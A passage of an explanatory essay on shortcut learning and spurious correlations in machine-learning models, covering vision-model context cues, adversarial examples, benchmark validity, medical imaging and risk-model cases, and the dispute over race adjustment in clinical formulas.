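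The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ordinary ImageNet classification, but only 0.05 on the worst combination of car, background and object. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31%, 74% and 86% on that combination. Training data mattered more than size, as models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion captioned images averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much bigger models behind today's chatbots.

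*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds the same kind of error in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. CLIP tends to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" when an image shows railway tracks, whatever object is on them. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also finds it in visual question-answering models, which often confuse an object's colour with that of its surroundings.

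*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train such models not to report objects based on context alone. In one version, the researchers mask the object in a photograph and train the model to stop saying that the object is there. They aim to bring the probability of a "yes" based on context alone close to zero without changing answers based on the object itself. This reduced false reports of objects in most of their tests. A target of zero is sensible for deciding whether a train is visible, but it would be bad for someone who wants to know what is probably coming down the tracks in fog.

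It can also be unclear which information an experiment has removed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested two models on questions about whether a certain object appears in a picture. When the researchers deleted a random three quarters of the pieces into which the models divide an image, accuracy fell by only about 3%. The models may have been guessing from the question and from what usually appears together, or the remaining quarter may have been enough to find the object.

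### When removing a cue makes predictions worse

In these experiments the background sometimes carried information that the object did not, for instance when the object was hard to see. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a cue can reduce accuracy even when the other inputs fully determine the answer.

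They give a small example with three legitimate features, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, which determine both the correct answer $y$ and a spurious feature $s$:

$$
y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3
$$

The feature $s$ adds no information beyond the three legitimate features. But the model must learn the rule from a single training example, in which $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = z_3 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many rules fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as research suggests roughly happens in neural networks.

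Without $s$, the model has to put a weight of 2 on $z_1$, and the sum of squares is 4. With $s$, it can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which fits equally well with a sum of only 2. The two models then make these predictions:

$$
\hat{y}_{\text{without}} = 2z_1, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{with}} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3
$$

Neither model has seen $z_2$ or $z_3$ vary. The model without $s$ ignores them, while the model with $s$ has in effect guessed that they affect the answer as they affect $s$. That guess is right for $z_2$ and wrong for $z_3$:

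| New case | Value of s | Correct answer | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Removing $s$ therefore hurts people who differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps people who differ mainly in $z_3$. Khani and Liang derive the exact condition for linear models, which depends on how the new cases vary in ways that the training data did not. They also prove that removing the spurious feature may not help even if the data are balanced. In another of their examples, removing one of two spurious features raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

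Neural networks showed similar effects. One network classified photographs of celebrities by whether they were wearing lipstick, and also received a separate yes-or-no entry for earrings. Removing the cue meant deleting this entry, though any earrings remained visible in the photographs.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the earrings entry | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
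| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

In another experiment, on abusive comments, removing identity words such as "gay" lowered overall accuracy by about one point. Among comments that contained "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on the toxic ones and rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones. Some of the labels were biased, since annotators had marked the phrase "username is gay" as toxic. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from matching labels that Khani and Liang thought were wrong.

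A Stanford AI Lab post about this work gives three reasons why removing a spurious cue may reduce accuracy. The legitimate features may be too noisy, as in a blurred photograph. The removal may damage those features, for example by erasing a weightlifter's barbell along with signs of gender. Or there may be too few varied training examples, the case Khani and Liang analyse. The remedies are, respectively, sharper images, more careful removal and more data.

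In the lipstick experiment, the network had only 1,000 labelled photographs. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings entry to label 50,000 more, then trained a second network on all of them without the entry. The second network's accuracy was 83.2%, almost as high as with the cue. So when removing a cue lowers accuracy, the network didn't necessarily need the cue, because more data might make up for the loss.

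### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Researchers can remove backgrounds or earrings because they know to look for them, but classifiers also use patterns that nobody would have thought to list. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, often so slightly that people notice no difference. Many researchers thought that such alterations exploited random quirks of the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training networks only on adversarial examples.

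The researchers altered a photograph of a dog, for example, imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole dataset and trained a new network on the resulting pictures, whose labels looked wrong to any person. They then tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture in a class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what a person could see in the pictures would learn the wrong answers. The network trained on this version still got 43.7% right.

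The invisible patterns therefore predict the answer in new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues argue that training does not favor ears or a tail over other equally predictive features, and that calling these patterns fragile assumes a human idea of which images are similar. All of these patterns would be acceptable if cues only had to generalize to similar data, but none would be if classifiers had to use human-like reasons.

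One objection is that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so what that network had learned could have leaked into the new training set. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that it could only have leaked through the invisible patterns. That is a good defence of the claim that the patterns are predictive, but it doesn't show whether they belong to the animals in the photographs or arise from the way networks process images.

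The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks accuracy cannot answer this. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that a pattern can be an artefact, which comes from an interaction between the world and the instrument observing it and is neither random noise nor a feature of the thing under study. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, though nothing in the scene looks like the flare. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably set off a visual migraine. The shimmering shape perfectly predicted being in that forest, even though it was not part of the forest.

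Testing a model on new data will not expose such an artefact, because the artefact remains predictive there. A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact, either. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real differences in plumage that are invisible to most people. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of where a network's patterns come from, to help predict when they will mislead.

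An artefact can be useful once people understand it, as when weather forecasters use the Doppler effect to estimate speed. Buckner also describes a distortion that a common mathematical technique adds to heart recordings. The distortion could help someone measure the rhythm but cause serious mistakes in calibrating a pacemaker. So even with a complete theory, some decisions would depend on the user's purpose.

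Buckner suggests training networks of different designs and checking which patterns appear in all of them, but concedes that this requires knowing which design choices matter. Another suggestion is to intervene, since changing a real feature should have effects in the world, whereas removing an artifact of the network would not. This returns to the causal criterion, which requires knowing what causes what. The origin of the patterns is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store many features in overlapping form, which would make them at least partly a product of the network.

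### Training data that fit two rules

Suppose that all the code in a training set has Spanish text and all the prose is in English. Someone could collect these examples to separate code from prose or to separate Spanish from English. When researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on such data and then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language, which is a mistake only if the task was to find code.

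The researchers repeated the test with hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 features. The classifiers usually relied on features that are obvious throughout a passage, such as its language, rather than subtler ones, such as whether the passage contains a false claim. The data did not identify the intended feature, so a person had to name it in an instruction. Adding the instruction usually made the trained model rely more on that feature, but it hardly affected simpler classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

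*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests vision models on multiple-choice questions. In one prompt, it instructs the model to describe any features of the image that might be spurious and then answer without using them. The prompt does not specify what makes a feature spurious, so the model has to apply some standard of its own.

### Choosing the test

Researchers compare remedies for shortcuts on benchmarks, which are standard datasets with a fixed way of scoring. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the remedies often rank differently from one benchmark to another. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds, where the background misleads a model about the type of bird, was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

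They proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups of examples than on others, different remedies should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the remedies similarly. A benchmark built from the photographs of Xiao and colleagues failed all three. Ordinary training did about equally well on all its groups, so a remedy had no weaker group to improve. The benchmark is therefore a poor way to rank remedies, but this does not undermine the comparison of matching and random backgrounds.

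Bell and colleagues advise developers to use the benchmark most similar to their own problem. They measure similarity by how much a model's performance on the worst-off group improves when training gives more weight to rare groups. Picking a remedy this way gave the best results on five of eight datasets. But the method works only if someone has already divided the examples into groups, which means deciding which cue is suspect. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may contain ideas about which cues are spurious that fit only some contexts.

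A model's average performance can hide failures on groups that nobody thought to define. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes a 2025 study in which the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6–75% of the data from a new setting. The researchers searched for examples on which the ranking reversed, so the study shows that such groups exist but not that a particular cue causes the reversal.

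In the lipstick experiment, whether the network should keep the earrings entry depends on how accuracy is scored. Removing the entry lowers average accuracy by one percentage point, but raises accuracy on the worst-off group, people who wear only earrings, by 26 points. That group makes up 3.4% of the photographs. People who wear both earrings and lipstick make up 15.8%, and accuracy on them falls by 11 points. Researchers can measure these effects for any cue they know how to remove, but the measurements don't determine how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, and more photographs wouldn't change that.

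## Medical models that relied on hospital, scanner and treatment cues

The expert criterion should be easy to apply in medicine, because most people agree on who the experts are. Doctors have found several models relying on cues they reject. In the best-known case, however, the doctors thought the model had learned something true about their patients, and the problem was how a hospital might use it.

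### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and reanalyses one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. The asthma finding comes from this pneumonia work, not from the paper's separate study of readmission to hospital within 30 days.

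One of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

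The rule is correct for someone who wants to forecast deaths under existing care. In the notation of interventions, that person needs $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$. Someone who decides whom to admit needs a different probability:

$$
P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{treat at home}))
$$

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when given intensive care and 25% would die if sent home, while 11% of other patients die. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Caruana and colleagues describe. A model trained on the hospital's records would rank the asthmatic patients as the safest. If the hospital then sent its safest patients home, five times as many asthmatic patients would die. The model's predictions for them would also stop being accurate, because they depended on the care the hospital had withdrawn.

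In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called this a good model for health insurers that needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Even an insurer would need the repair if it used the forecast to decide whether to pay for intensive care. So asthma can be a right or a wrong reason for the same low score, depending on how people use it. Ross and colleagues require a model's rules to conform to experts' knowledge about the problem, but experts can't apply that test until they know which decision the model is for.

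Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, because they knew how to correct the way a network handled asthma but could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

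Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was accurate but still readable. Theirs adds up a separate contribution from each input:

$$
\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)
$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $f_j$ is a curve that shows how the risk changes with input $x_j$. The last sum covers a few pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but an expert can see that curve and delete or redraw it.

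Redrawing the asthma curve takes more knowledge than spotting that it is wrong. Doctors know that asthma should raise the risk of a patient who stays at home, but the records contain few such patients from which to estimate the increase, and withholding care to measure it would usually be unethical. Experts were less certain about other curves, such as those in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care was again the reason, but wanted to investigate before removing either curve.

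Another curve showed a lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. Doctors probably do not order this test for patients who look healthy. A missing result therefore gives the model information about a doctor's judgment of the patient, but it would no longer do so if the hospital began to test everyone.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

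A model that reads X-rays can pick up similar information from the image itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained networks on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested them on new patients. The table gives the AUC:

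| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. In nearly three quarters of the possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient in the combined test, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues scored every patient by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

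They then varied the strength of the cue by changing how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each new training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Only the division of cases had changed, so this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

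The metal token for which this study is famous, which technicians use to mark left or right, mattered less than people often think. Bell and Wang describe the pneumonia model as relying on the token, but the heatmap that highlights it comes from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. That network was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and it could do so without the token. It divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the token would therefore have left most of the information that identified the hospital.

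The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a patient as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. A network that recognised Mount Sinai was therefore partly predicting how the software labelled images rather than whether patients were ill.

In Indiana, the network trained on images from both hospitals still did better than the other two. A hospital there choosing among the three might reasonably have picked it, despite its having the most obvious shortcut, because its training data also covered the most patients. Its better performance may be due to chance, however, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

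### COVID-19 and borrowed X-rays

Two years later, researchers rushing to detect COVID-19 built datasets by taking images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so the source of an image was enough to tell whether the patient was infected. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 images of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. They expected fewer shortcuts in their second dataset, which they built from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain.

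The AUC was above 0.99 for both datasets on new images from the same sources, but it fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 when DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset. They considered whether the networks had learned real signs of disease that looked different in the other dataset. Many of the published images probably showed obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

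Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images and the left and right markers, the image edges or the diaphragm in others. To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The new marker raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 in the uninfected patient's image from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

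They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Testing at another hospital would not expose every shortcut, because some also work there. For instance, networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray at a new hospital. If more men than women were infected at both hospitals, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 at both.

In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised developers to collect both infected and uninfected cases from every hospital and to ask clinicians which confounders a model might find. Some evidence suggests that involving clinicians helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular COVID-19 dataset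 assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

Clinicians do not notice everything, though. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could always tell which of the two departments an image came from. Zech and colleagues, several of whom worked in hospitals, found out why only when they went through the images by hand.

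### When a portable scanner is evidence

A doctor who knew that COVID-19 was more common among men would be right to take a patient's sex into account. Doctors also consider where a patient is, who referred them and how common a disease is in the area. Zech and colleagues point out that radiologists normally interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's history, and that a suspicious image without suitable symptoms is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. Forbidding a model to use the same kind of information may therefore seem unfair.

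Staff bring a portable scanner to the bedside when a patient is too unstable to go to the radiology department, so its use is evidence that the patient is seriously ill. Even among portable scans at Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common in those from the wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%).

The trouble starts when a doctor combines the model's answer with what they already know. Suppose that 20% of all patients who have an X-ray have pneumonia, but 50% of those who have a portable one do. The odds are then 1 to 4 for patients in general and 1 to 1 for those with a portable scan, so the scanner multiplies the odds by 4. Suppose also that a shadow on the lung doubles the odds, whichever scanner took the image. For a patient with a portable scan and a shadow, the correct odds are

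$$
\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 \times 2 = 2,
$$

which is a probability of 67%. If the model has already counted the scanner and the doctor counts the patient's condition again, the odds become

$$
\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 \times 4 \times 2 = 8,
$$

or 89%. The doctor thinks there are two independent pieces of evidence, but the model has partly repeated what the doctor told it by ordering a portable scan.

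The same cue would be useful in a program that only sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays, because the aim is to move the sickest patients up the queue and nobody counts the patient's condition a second time. In an intensive care unit where every patient has a portable scan, the cue would not distinguish patients with pneumonia from the others, and a model that relied on it might raise false alarms throughout the unit. A hospital therefore has to decide whether the model or the doctor will take the setting into account, and tell the doctor which it chose.

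Some cues appear too late to help with diagnosis. In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show such a tube, which is easier to see than the condition itself. A model that looks for tubes could miss untreated patients arriving at an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model may generalize well, because hospitals everywhere use tubes. The connection is also causal, since the disease leads to the treatment. The tube could therefore pass tests of both generalization and causation, but a doctor would reject it as a cue because it is inserted only after someone has diagnosed the condition.

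### How much the cases can show

Researchers write up shortcuts when they find them, so published cases are weak evidence of how common shortcuts are. The COVID-19 datasets had close to the worst possible design for avoiding shortcuts. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between performance at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals and found a significant drop in three, although the small number of pneumonia cases in the Indiana data may have hidden other drops.

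The 2025 study that Jarvis describes searched for failures more systematically. It compared thousands of models and tried to exclude patients who were hard to diagnose. Some chest X-ray models that improved diagnosis overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier cases as bad luck with unusual datasets. But without knowing which cue caused these failures, a doctor can't tell whether the models' reasons were wrong or only worked less well for these patients.

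Heatmaps often cannot settle that question either. They show where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there, so a bright patch over the lungs could reflect pneumonia or the sharpness of the whole image. Zech and colleagues call such methods "inexact". The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues is better evidence because they changed the cue and measured the effect, but researchers can only swap a cue they have already guessed.

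### Knee pain that the standard grading missed

Doctors who look for shortcuts may also reject a cue because their own knowledge is incomplete. Research on knee osteoarthritis, a painful wear of the joint, gives a likely example. Radiologists grade the disease from X-rays on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress.

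In 2021, computer scientists, economists and a physician tested this explanation with a network that predicted pain from X-rays. Their data covered 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, and they set aside about a third of the patients for testing. They trained the network mainly to predict the patient's own pain score, from 0 for the worst pain to 100 for none, rather than a radiologist's grade. They also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other standard features, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. They did not give it race as an input.

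Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network score accounted for 43%. The grade and the other standard features together explained 73% of the variation in the network's scores, leaving 27% to features that radiologists do not normally record.

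The researchers found that the network's scores predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups. This is evidence against the worry, raised by the COVID-19 cases, that the network had recognised patients' race from the image and used it to guess their pain. They also found no sign that it relied on image artefacts or on features specific to one clinic. When they retrained it without any Black patients, it explained much less of the gap than networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. This suggests that the signs it used are more common or more varied in Black patients' knees, though nobody knows what those signs are.

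If developers had used the standard grading to decide which parts of the image were relevant and penalised the network for using anything else, they might have trained it to ignore this signal. The experts' knowledge came from a narrow group of patients, and the network could improve on it because the researchers had trained it on patients' own reports of knee pain. Accepting only reasons that radiologists recognise would have favoured the less accurate measure.

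The network's score is still a weak guide to any one patient's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. But it could affect treatment, because patients with a more severe grade are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that offered surgery to patients with both severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage by the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. They could not test whether surgery would help these additional patients. A trial could find out even if radiologists never identified the features the network uses.

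## The dispute over race in clinical formulas

The knee pain researchers could compare their network with a single grading scale that radiologists share, but doctors have no shared standard for using race. For decades, American hospitals have used formulas that adjust the result according to the patient's race. Many of these formulas fit on one line, so anyone can see that race affects the output, but doctors disagree about whether it should.

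### One patient under two kidney formulas

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once this estimate, called the eGFR, falls to 20.

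The two standard American formulas multiplied the estimate for patients identified as Black, the first by 1.210 and its 2009 successor by 1.159. The developers had found higher average creatinine in Black people than in white people, and *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that this difference remained among people with the same measured GFR. Without a correction, a formula would make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. Some researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) cites analyses that cast doubt on this explanation.

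In 2021, researchers fitted the formula again without race. For a man whose creatinine $S$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two versions are:

$$
\text{eGFR}_{2009} = 141 \times (S/0.9)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159\ \text{[if Black]}
$$

$$
\text{eGFR}_{2021} = 142 \times (S/0.9)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}
$$

For men aged 60, they give these results:

| Patient | Creatinine | 2009 formula | 2021 formula |
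|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 3.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| White man | 3.5 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| White man | 3.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 |

The Black man with a creatinine of 3.5 does not qualify for the waiting list under the 2009 formula but does under the 2021 one. The white man with a creatinine of 3.3 qualifies under the 2009 formula but not the 2021 one. Under the 2009 formula, a Black man reached the estimate of 20 needed to join the list only when a white man with the same creatinine would have been at 17.3. If that white man's estimate fell by 2 points a year, the Black man would join the list more than a year after him.

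### The case against race adjustment

Vyas and two fellow physicians collected examples of race adjustment from several branches of medicine. They argue that race is an unreliable proxy for genetic difference, that developers often gave no reason for an adjustment, and that many adjustments could direct care away from Black patients.

An American Heart Association score for the risk of dying from heart failure adds three points for any patient who is not Black. The association gives no rationale for the points. Doctors use the score to decide who sees a cardiologist, so Black patients may get less attention. A heart surgery calculator puts the risk of death from a bypass operation at 0.492% for a low-risk white patient and 0.586% for an otherwise identical Black patient. Its developers acknowledge they do not know why outcomes differ. The higher estimate could steer Black patients away from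 an operation. As with asthma and pneumonia, whether a low score helps or harms a patient depends on the decision that follows.

A calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. In the underlying study, marital status and insurance type also correlated with success, but the developers left both out, so predictive power alone does not explain why they included race.

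Vyas and colleagues mostly describe harms that may happen, and they acknowledge that defenders of the kidney adjustment worry that removing it could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment of Black patients. They argue that as long as nobody knows why creatinine differs, doctors should "favor practices that may alleviate health inequities". Black Americans already have higher rates of kidney failure, so Vyas and colleagues consider a delayed referral the worse mistake.

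### When leaving race out makes the estimate worse

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes a case in which ignoring race may harm Black patients. A family history of colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but some patients don't know their relatives' medical history, and some clinicians never ask about it. If this happens more often to Black patients, the absence of a recorded history is weaker evidence that their risk is low, and a formula that treats all patients without a recorded history alike will underestimate Black patients' risk.

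They tested this on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%), although a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among white participants but by 0.98 among Black participants, for whom it was almost useless as a predictor.

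Zink and colleagues then compared a model without race to one that included race and let the weight of family history differ between the groups. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. When they flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black participants made up 66.1% of those flagged under the model without race, slightly less than their share of the sample, and 74.4% under the model with race, somewhat more than their share. The model with race ranked patients only slightly better overall, with an AUC of 0.613 instead of 0.606.

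Poor records probably explain only part of this. Among people with no known family history, the adjusted model gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of cancer. If a tenth of these Black participants actually had a family history that doubled their risk, and none of the white participants did, the Black group's average risk would rise by only 10%. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. Race therefore stands in for conditions that the model does not measure well, although the main results held when they added education, income and insurance.

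The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Vyas and colleagues ask doctors to check whether an adjustment relieves inequities or makes them worse, and one that gets more Black patients screened for cancer seems to relieve them. Zink and colleagues accept that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and warn that adjusting for race can do harm if the outcome in the training data is itself biased. A doctor could accept both papers and use race in colorectal screening but not in kidney formulas. Someone who thinks medicine should never sort patients by race would reject both uses, however well the model predicts.

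### Who gained and who lost

Removing race from the kidney formula reduced the estimated number of Americans with chronic kidney disease. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports an estimate for 246.6 million people, with 29.6 million having the disease under the 2009 formula and 26.9 million under the 2021 one. The change was intended to stop doctors missing disease in Black patients, but the total fell because most Americans are not Black, and the new formula raised their estimated kidney function.

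According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests, the 2021 formula slightly overestimates GFR in people who are not Black and underestimates it in Black people. Black patients are diagnosed and referred earlier but risk unnecessary treatment, while some other patients with early kidney disease may now go undiagnosed. The developers divided the error between the groups by refitting the formula. Only deleting the 1.159 multiplier would have left everyone else's estimates unchanged but underestimated Black patients' GFR by more.

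The network that runs the American transplant waiting list barred race-based formulas in 2022. In 2023 it began requiring hospitals to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. Thousands of candidates have received credit, often a year or more. The credit did not add kidneys to the supply, so each candidate who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else.

Lung tests changed in a similar way. A patient breathes out into a machine, and the laboratory compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Laboratories also used to factor in race and expected lower values for Black patients, so the same result looked closer to normal if the patient was Black. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended a single equation, GLI Global. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in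 Review 2024* points out that this equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, and is "race neutral" only in that nobody selects an equation by race.

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that switching to race-neutral equations raised the number of Black people classed as having restriction (reduced lung capacity) by nearly 40%. More than 10% of the Black people in the study were newly classed this way, and more than 20% had their impairment rated as more severe. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reanalysed tests from a diverse group of patients and found that normal results became less common for Black patients and more common for white and Hispanic patients.

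Depending on how it is used, a worse result can bring a patient earlier treatment or a disability payment, or it can lose them a job or an operation. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) describes two studies that led the US Department of Veterans Affairs to suspend its switch to the new equation. One study predicted that disability benefits would shift towards Black veterans. The other suggested that surgeons might be less willing to remove lung cancers from Black patients whose results now looked worse. The department had quickly adopted the kidney formula without race in 2021.

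Kidney researchers can check an estimate against a measured GFR. Lung specialists have no such standard for deciding which equation is right, but they can follow patients over time. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that Black patients reclassified from normal to abnormal under the new equation later followed a similar course to Black patients who were abnormal under both equations. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal resembled those who were normal under both. The study covered one medical centre, and its first author is a leading critic of race adjustment, but it is the right kind of evidence because the course of a disease does not depend on which equation a laboratory uses.

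### Race in the image itself

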